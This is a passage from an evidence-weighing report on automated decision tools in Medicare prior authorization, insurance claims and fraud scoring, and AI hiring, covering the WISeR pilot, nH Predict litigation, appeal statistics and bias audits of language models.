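To answer this question, researchers would have to identify patients who went without treatment, ask independent doctors to compare their records with Medicare's criteria, and then follow the patients' health. Billing data would not be enough for the last step because, as Bair points out, they contain little information about pain or mobility. Levin-Scherz's title describes the reduction as one in "low value care," which goes further than the evidence, and he accepts that some patients might benefit from these treatments.

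The study also can't isolate the effect of AI. The pilot states got prior authorization, new contractors, new software and a new payment formula at the same time, while the comparison states got none. A pilot without AI might have produced the same fall, since paperwork alone can discourage requests. Barnett worries that doctors may adapt so well that the extra work changes little about who gets care.

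### The released records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presented about 1,000 pages of them in September. CMS's letters to four of the six companies became public in October.

CMS expects companies to answer requests within three days, but EFF reports that they took longer on a significant number of requests in the first few months. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

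These figures do not measure how many denials were wrongful. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, so one patient may account for several denials and still get the treatment. A high denial rate could result from an overly strict company, from doctors leaving out required documents, or from many requests that did not meet the criteria.

Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a report for *Newsweek*, describes the letters that CMS sent in February and March and the companies' replies:

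| Company | State | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients | Cited a late, compressed start and technical faults that did not affect clinical review |
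| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the release |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

Zyter also said it was, by February 28, meeting the pilot's deadlines. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines for a plan to correct its problems.

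The letters are strong evidence of these problems because CMS runs the pilot and has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. But the letters cover only the first three months and don't show what happened to individual patients.

The released records include doctors' answers to a feedback form about Innovaccer. Several doctors described patients in severe pain who waited weeks for a decision, and one reported cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. People with complaints are more likely to fill in such a form, so the answers can show that delays hurt some patients but not how many.

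The best-known figures on waiting times come from an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association. Hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, and that they had hired extra staff for the paperwork. The survey covered 16 hospitals in only three hospital systems, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Hospitals also lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results in a report on the pilot. The survey is reasonable evidence of long delays at those hospitals, but it can't show whether patients needed the procedures or how long patients waited in the other five states.

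### What went wrong, and whether AI was the cause

Much of the documented trouble came from ordinary software and data links, and even a perfectly accurate model would not have prevented it. Every request needs a tracking number from Medicare's claims system, which processes requests in batches and can take 24 to 36 hours to create one. That can use up a third to a half of the three days before anyone judges the request. RISE's *New report* says that numbers often reached doctors days late, and that Medicare's claims contractors did not accept some of the authorization numbers the companies had issued.

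Poor preparation made these problems worse. The pilot started six months after CMS announced it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did so, patients in Ohio faced early delays because the company could not deliver decisions, not because its model was too strict. The long telephone waits that doctors reported suggest some companies also had too few staff, although the released letters do not separate staffing problems from technical ones.

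The payment design is a vulnerability, even if no company has exploited it, because companies earn more from denials that doctors do not contest. EFF has not reported any document showing that a company denied a valid request in order to earn more. Virtix's high denial rate is consistent with that motive, but also with several innocent explanations.

Errors by the AI itself are the least documented part of the public evidence. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias and tendency to invent facts, but its list of the released records includes no results from such tests. How much the software affects decisions is also uncertain. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports an engineer's claim that CMS employees make the final decisions, which would leave the AI with little or no role. The claim rests on one person's account and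 conflicts with CMS's own description of the pilot. The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told the publication that CMS was better placed to discuss denial rates.

To find the AI's errors, an auditor would need the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and an independent doctor's opinion on the same request. Without the software's recommendation, the auditor can't tell whether a clinician made a mistake or accepted one from the software. A clinician must review every denial but may still accept the software's errors, because reviewers are prone to automation bias.

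Bair proposes that CMS make companies disclose whether their AI only extracts documents, chooses which requests need closer review, or recommends decisions. Companies would also state in each denial which criterion the request failed, what evidence was missing, and whether the problem was medical or only in the documentation. CMS already requires a detailed explanation in every denial letter, but a standard format would let researchers count the reasons and check whether some groups of patients lose treatment over paperwork more often than others.

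### Legal and budget status

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance, but in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO answered that it meets the legal definition of a rule whether or not it is guidance. The law exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect people outside the agency. GAO decided that the exemption did not apply because the new reviews could change which claims Medicare pays. Hanson reports that GAO also found that the notice in effect transfers authority over certain claims to the companies. GAO did not examine whether the companies' decisions were correct.

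Opponents then tried to repeal the pilot, but the Senate rejected the attempt 46 to 50 along party lines on July 16 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

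The pilot was still operating in early December 2026. The temporary law expires on December 11, so opponents could try to add a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the program. EFF's lawsuit continues, but it seeks records and would not stop the pilot.

WISeR may expand if it survives. CMS has said that it may add companies, regions and services, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possibilities. CMS chose the current treatments partly because most patients can safely wait for them. For a cancer patient, a wait as long as the 83 days in the released records could let the disease spread.

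## Insurance claims: lawsuits, internal documents and appeal statistics

Prior authorization, which the WISeR pilot brought to traditional Medicare in six states, is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the program. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* by KFF, a health policy research organization. These facilities provide nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, so an insurer can save a lot by ending stays a few days sooner.

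Patients have sued several insurers over the software that helps manage such decisions. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. But a complaint gives only one side's allegations, and courts have not ruled on most of those below.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The best-known of these programs is nH Predict, from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several insurers. UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans began using naviHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020.

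The lawsuit against UnitedHealth describes a database of six million past patients, according to Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The program compares a new patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those records, and predicts how much care the patient should need. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, the risk of a return to the hospital, and where similar patients went after discharge, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

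If similar patients stayed for an average of 17 days, some may have left after 10 days and others after 30, so the average is a poor guide for someone who catches an infection in the second week. And if insurers stopped paying for some of those earlier stays too soon, the model would learn to predict short stays for similar patients. The algorithm that treated low health care spending as a sign of good health had the same kind of flaw.

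UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators (licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists) use the estimates to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the stay is still necessary. A coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who the company says apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Even on this account, the program can influence when someone reviews a stay, and therefore when a denial becomes possible.

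### Targets for staff

STAT, a health news site, found evidence that the algorithm had a much stronger influence. naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. Employees who didn't follow the projections closely risked losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for the series, *Denied by AI*. UnitedHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

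The awards entry calls the 1% margin an overall target, so it probably applied to the total for many patients rather than to each stay. For a single 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If a coordinator had 50 patients with a projected total of 850 days, the margin would be 8.5 days, and nine extra days for one patient would exceed it unless others left earlier than projected. A target like this gives staff a reason to resist a long stay even when the rules allow them to approve it.

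The documents are good evidence that naviHealth held its staff to the predictions. They don't show how many patients lost care they were entitled to, because a stay that ended on the projected day may have ended at the right time.

### Did the algorithm raise the denial rate?

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on documents from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, and that its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities increased ninefold.

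The rise came after UnitedHealth started using nH Predict, but the company had also brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures, so the timing doesn't show which of these caused the increase. The figures cover requests to begin care, whereas the main complaint about nH Predict is that it ends care too soon.

Other evidence suggests that naviHealth could deny many requests without nH Predict. It denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of hospital, and the court hearing the lawsuit accepted this when it decided which documents the company had to produce. STAT also reported that UnitedHealth had secret rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment,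 from getting rehabilitation at all, and replacing the algorithm would not remove such rules.

Internal documents in the Senate report show that naviHealth told customer service staff in April 2022 not to guide providers through its prior authorization questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. They also show that by that December, UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, had a working group on using machine learning to predict which cases patients were most likely to appeal and win. An insurer could use such predictions to approve valid requests sooner or to find denials that patients wouldn't challenge. The working group's existence doesn't show which use the company intended.

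### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility that July, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year until he died. The estates of Lokken and another patient sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, knowing that few patients would appeal.

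The other patient, Dale Tetzloff, had a stroke at 74, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. According to the complaint, the insurer refused to pay for more after 20 days. Tetzloff won an appeal, but the insurer refused again after 40 days. A patient who wins one appeal may therefore soon have to begin another.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth agrees that Lokken had the fractures, received physical therapy in early July, appealed, and got no coverage for his care after the denial. It denies the central allegations, including that it used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

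In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. They depend on plan documents in which UnitedHealthcare promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore consider who or what made the decisions, and may not consider whether they were medically correct. A win for the plaintiffs would establish that the company broke a promise, but not that the patients needed the care, and UnitedHealth could win even if its doctors had denied necessary care on their own.

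By February 2026, UnitedHealth had given the plaintiffs more than 5,500 documents. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on the savings it expected from naviHealth, coordinators' evaluations and pay, and its internal AI board's reviews of the program.

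But the court let the company withhold the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines because it was not persuaded that these mattered to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what managers wanted from nH Predict without being able to test its accuracy. *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, advises policyholders who sue insurers to ask for AI training data, but the Lokken order shows that a judge may refuse.

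In September 2026, the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage, and the court had not certified it as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients. The plaintiffs want to recover premiums they say they overpaid (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). They objected when UnitedHealth sought to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. On September 1, the court allowed the company to amend its answer (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth has also reserved the right to argue that the plaintiffs did not finish the required appeals and sued the wrong party (*Joint Status Report*, 2025).

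The court's May schedule, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), set December 31, 2026, as the deadline to request class certification and called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may slip because the court asked the parties in its September entry to propose extensions.

### The suits against Humana and Cigna

Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action with nearly identical allegations, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Any flaw in nH Predict could therefore affect patients of more than one insurer.

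The suit against Cigna concerns a different kind of software, PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." It checks whether Cigna covers the procedure for the diagnosis on the claim, so it is closer to a fixed rule than to a predictive model. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. Nobody can read a medical record that fast, so if the allegation is true, the doctors' review was a formality. The denials could still have been right, since a simple rule can be right about most claims. Testing this would require comparing the denied claims with the patients' records.

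### What appeals reveal about errors

The most quoted figure from the Lokken complaint is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The plaintiffs inferred it from appeals, more than 90% of which they say succeeded. National figures show why that inference fails.

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *KFF: MA insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization determinations in 2023* (2025). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed ones at least in part. That divides the denials into three groups:

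| Outcome | Denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | about 306,000 | 9.6% |
| Appealed and upheld | about 69,000 | 2.1% |
| Never appealed | about 2,826,000 | 88.3% |

Assume for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. Let *u* be the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

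error rate = 9.6% + 88.3% × *u*.

The error rate across all denials is 9.6% if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 27% if 20% of them were, and 97.9% if all of them were. It equals the 81.7% overturn rate only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

There are reasons to doubt that they were. Doctors probably appeal most often when they have a strong case, which would make *u* lower than the overturn rate. But very sick patients and those without family to help may give up on good cases. We can't tell from the appeal figures how far these effects offset each other.

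The same calculation for nH Predict gives an even wider range. The complaint says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would mean 200 appeals out of 100,000 denials. At the complaint's 90% success rate for appeals, about 180 of those would succeed. The other 99,800 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. The 0.2% is also doubtful as a share of denials, since it is far below the 11.7% for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

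The error rate among denials also differs from a model's overall error rate. If an insurer denies 140 of 1,000 requests and 90% of those denials are wrong, it has made 126 wrongful denials. That would be a terrible record, but the wrongful denials would make up 12.6% of all its decisions, not 90%.

The outcome of an appeal also doesn't reliably show whether the original denial was correct. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing test result, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. An upheld denial can also be wrong. Lokken lost his appeals, so the plaintiffs' lead case would count as a correct denial in this calculation.

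### The inspector general's figures

The best recent evidence on nursing facilities comes from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organizations denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those it handled. When its denials were appealed, 97% were overturned.

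These numbers may have nothing to do with nH Predict, even though they seem to confirm the complaint's 90% figure. UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the requests that the inspector general studied. If that is true, naviHealth's first reviews of those requests went badly wrong without the program.

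As calculated earlier, insurers reversed about 17% of all nursing facility denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. HHS OIG concluded only that some patients had at first been refused necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed were a concern. It also found that insurers denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else, and recommended that Medicare find out why.

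Overturn rates also vary by type of care. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. An insurer's overall overturn rate could therefore change with the mix of requests it receives, even if its reviewers are just as accurate as before.

More appeal data of the same kind won't narrow the range much. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, patients appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. That again works out to about 9% of all denials being reversed.

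A fairly small study could narrow this range considerably. Suppose independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 400 unappealed denials from 2023 and judged 30% of them wrong. The margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate for all denials would be roughly 32% to 40%, instead of 10% to 98%. Medicare or an insurer could commission such a review without seeing any source code.

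### Fraud scores for home and car claims

A claim after a fire or a car crash usually depends on whether the insurer believes the claimant. A fraud model scores the claim using details such as how recently the policy began, earlier claims and the repair estimate. An investigator who receives a flagged claim may ask for receipts, inspect the damage or interview the claimant.

Insurers have a good argument for scoring claims for fraud. Fraud raises premiums for honest customers, and staff can't investigate every claim. If a score picks out the suspicious ones, the insurer can pay the others faster. Al-Ansary (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in health insurance fraud detection*, adds that manual audits and fixed rules have become less effective as fraud has grown more sophisticated.

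The insurer chooses the threshold for investigating claims, but the claimant bears most of the cost of delay. Suppose an investigation costs the insurer $500 and catching a false claim saves it $10,000. The insurer then benefits, on average, from investigating any claim with more than a 5% chance of fraud. Suppose also that the wait costs an honest claimant $1,500 in rent or car hire. If the insurer investigates 100 claims with a 10% chance of fraud, it spends $50,000 and saves $100,000, but the 90 honest claimants lose $135,000.

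Counting the honest claimants' losses changes the rule. If *p* is the probability of fraud, an investigation is worthwhile only when

10,000*p* > 500 + 1,500 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > about 17%.

In this example, the insurer profits from investigating claims with a 5% to 17% chance of fraud, even though the investigations cost more than they save once the claimant's losses are counted. The amounts are invented and real ones vary widely, but an insurer that ignores those losses will always set its threshold for investigating too low by this measure.

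### How accurate the fraud models are

Al-Ansary reviewed 33 studies of AI fraud detection in health insurance, published from 2016 to 2025, and concluded that AI consistently improved detection, but that few studies tested a model on data from another health system or measured its costs properly.

It also warns that high accuracy can be misleading when fraud is rare. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Detectors of altered photographs have the same problem.

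The review rates 31 of the 33 studies as "good," but these ratings deserve little weight. A single author assigned them using a checklist for economic evaluations. Almost every study received credit for identifying the relevant costs, even though the review describes thorough economic evaluation as generally limited. The studies also concern health insurance, where much of the fraud involves providers' billing, so their results may not apply to a homeowner's claim for a burned kitchen.

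State regulators have surveyed car and home insurers to find out how many use fraud models and for what purposes. To judge the harm to honest claimants, regulators would also need to know how many claims each insurer refers to investigators, in what share of those the investigators confirm fraud, and the average delay for people they clear.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, the plaintiffs allege that State Farm's claims software, including its fraud screening, subjects Black homeowners to more scrutiny and longer waits than white homeowners. They rely on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners more often reported delays and requests for extra paperwork. In September 2023, the judge dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims but let one proceed under the Fair Housing Act, a federal law against housing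 discrimination.

At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the software discriminates. The survey is evidence that customers experienced the claims process differently, but it can't show whether a model, an adjuster or differences in the claims themselves were the cause. State Farm's referral records could help answer that if they include each claim's score, the homeowner's race or a reasonable estimate of it, and the result of the investigation.

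## Hiring and firing: audits, a field experiment and court cases

The State Farm plaintiffs relied on the experiences of real customers, whose claims can differ in many ways besides the homeowner's race. Researchers who study hiring can remove such differences with a paired-application audit, in which they submit invented applications that are alike in all but one trait, usually the name. If one group of names consistently gets more replies, the reason must be the names or what readers infer from them.

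### The human baseline

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with about 83,000 applications to 108 companies, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). This is the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues later reanalyzed. Kline's team found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. This average can describe very few employers well, because the gap varied greatly between companies, and the fifth with the largest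 gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

Researchers now use this result as the human baseline for judging AI, which is slightly misleading because the experiment measured the whole process from application to reply, including any filtering software the companies used. It shows how large employers treated applicants, but not how recruiters would have treated them without software.

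### Fourteen language models as recruiters

Gao, Jiang and Yan tested language models as recruiters. For each of 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of 14 models saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

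Only pairs with two different answers affect the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and *n* the number of pairs, then

gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the audit's only model from 2023, *b* was 953, *c* was 443 and *n* was 24,024, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names. Gao and colleagues say this exceeds the gap in the field experiment, but they compare it with the experiment's 1.6-point gap, which is adjusted for employer and occupation. The experiment's unadjusted gap was 2.1 points, almost identical to the model's.

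Nine of the 13 later models favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were not statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with complete data favored women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

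The study describes this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggests that developers' later training first overcorrected an old bias and then moved toward neutrality. That is plausible, but the researchers included only one older-generation model and did not test the effect of training. Many of the later models were also small, cheap versions. The results show more firmly that an employer can't infer the direction of one model's bias from an audit of another. For example, in a pool of 10,000 Black and 10,000 white applicants with matching profiles, GPT-3.5-turbo would advance about 212 more white applicants, and Llama-3.1-8B about 301 more Black ones.

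### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Earlier audits had already produced conflicting results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, list studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models favored women and minorities, and others from 2024 in which models penalized minority applicants. One 2024 study found both, depending on whether the model compared candidates or proposed a salary. These audits used different models, résumés, names and questions, so nobody could tell which of those differences explained the conflict.

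A benchmark on charitable aid suggested that the type of question might be responsible. Models in that test favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some minority applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B (both open-weight), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each setting, they combined 12 basic profiles (résumés, credit files or descriptions of emergency patients) with 40 names signaling race and sex. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

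Before collecting the data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups in three settings with three types of question. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about two of these would look like bias by chance even if names had no effect on the models' answers. The researchers therefore applied a stricter threshold to the whole set, and none of the differences met it.

In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of profiles, and shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. The margin of error included zero and was narrow enough to rule out a gap like the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Ratings were 0.047 points higher for Black names on the five-point scale. This advantage was about half the one in the charity benchmark, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers let two of the models reason before answering.

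### How small a bias the study could detect

Finding no significant difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. This table shows the smallest racial difference that Vohra and Ravikiran could expect to detect four times out of five:

| Setting | Ratings, in points from 1 to 5 | Rankings, in places among four |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.06 | 0.25 (0.07 with extra data) |
| Lending | 0.04 | 0.13 |
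| Triage | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The ratings were a sensitive test in hiring, lending and triage, but the rankings were sensitive only in hiring, where the researchers collected more data after seeing the first results. In triage, the study might easily have missed a model placing Black patients an average of 0.2 places lower, equivalent to one place lower in every five rankings. The ranking penalty in the charity benchmark was only 0.067 places, and the results rule out a penalty of that size in hiring but not in lending or triage.

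The researchers also checked their method by planting artificial bias in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero.

Another difficulty is that models often recognize an audit. When four candidates had identical profiles except for their names, the models usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias, and they always ranked the candidates equal. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications. An employer would learn almost nothing from such a test about how the model treats real applicants, who are never identical. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised groups, in which the candidates' qualifications also varied. When asked an open question about those requests, the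 models called only 2% of them fairness tests.

The study also shows that an audit can easily produce a false alarm. In one check, rewording the instructions seemed to cut the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points. But the Black names in that check happened to be on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, while those with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

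### Arbitrary differences between applicants

The order of the applications had the clearest effect in the study. The candidate listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, which is like gaining one place in every nine rankings. On a common scale, the effect of order was 0.094, while the largest effect of race or sex was 0.049. The margin of error is too wide to say that order mattered more, but order mattered at least about as much as any trait the researchers tested.

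An order effect is a reliability fault, because the same applicant with the same rivals can win or lose an interview depending on which file the software loaded first. It doesn't necessarily discriminate against anyone, since a random order helps and hurts every group equally. But order can change a decision without changing anyone's qualifications, as can the hidden text that some applicants put in résumés.

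The order of candidates is often not random, either. If software lists them alphabetically, an order effect would favor the same surnames in every ranking, and because surnames vary between ethnic groups, this could lead to ethnic bias. If it lists the earliest applications first, the effect would favor people who had time to apply on the first day.

Employers can't correct for the effect of résumé order with a simple adjustment, because its direction varies. The four models that Roy and colleagues audited favored the résumé listed last, while the five in the three-sector study favored the first. Running each comparison in several random orders and averaging the results works in both cases, though it costs more.

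Small average gaps between groups can hide a similar problem with names. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to two candidates with the same profile in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The published gap implies that about 2,180 of those differences favored the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of them canceled out in the average.

Roy and colleagues found something similar in India. They compared surnames from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference overall, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. For one weakened software résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. With a threshold of 70, the surname alone would have decided whether Pooja got an interview. For a legal job, by contrast, Nemotron gave the higher score to the candidate with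 the disadvantaged group's surname. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show that such gaps can occur, but not how often.

### A field experiment with AI interviewers

Audits use invented applicants, so they can't show whether AI helps employers find people who do the job well. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) tested this with real applicants. They worked with a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose.

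The AI only conducted interviews. Human recruiters assessed every applicant based on the interview and a standardized test, and decided whom to hire. Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would produce worse results.

All three figures describe all applicants, not only those hired. The number who started work and the number who stayed a month rose by almost the same proportion, so new hires in the two groups were about equally likely to stay that long. The AI interviews therefore led to more hires without a visible drop in retention. A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job.

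Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick it.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of benefit than a before-and-after comparison. But the effect on total hiring may be smaller than the difference between the two groups. If the recruiters had a fixed number of vacancies, some offers to people the AI interviewed would have replaced offers to people in the other group, which would widen the difference. A month is also a short time to judge an employee. Since people made every decision, the results support using AI to gather information about applicants more than using it to reject them.

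### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the judge rejected claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group much more than others.

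To win on that theory, the plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. An employer can defend some practices with unequal effects by showing that they serve a legitimate purpose.

Workday is an unusual defendant because it didn't employ or reject any of the applicants. It says its customers make those decisions. Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to go ahead in 2024 because the complaint alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software. The tool at the center of the case, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting and labels the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Workday argued that this is not a recommendation. The judge answered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective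 Certification* (2025) that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically.

That order let the plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Hundreds of millions of people might therefore have qualified. At that stage, however, the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that the same system had affected everyone, not evidence that it discriminated.

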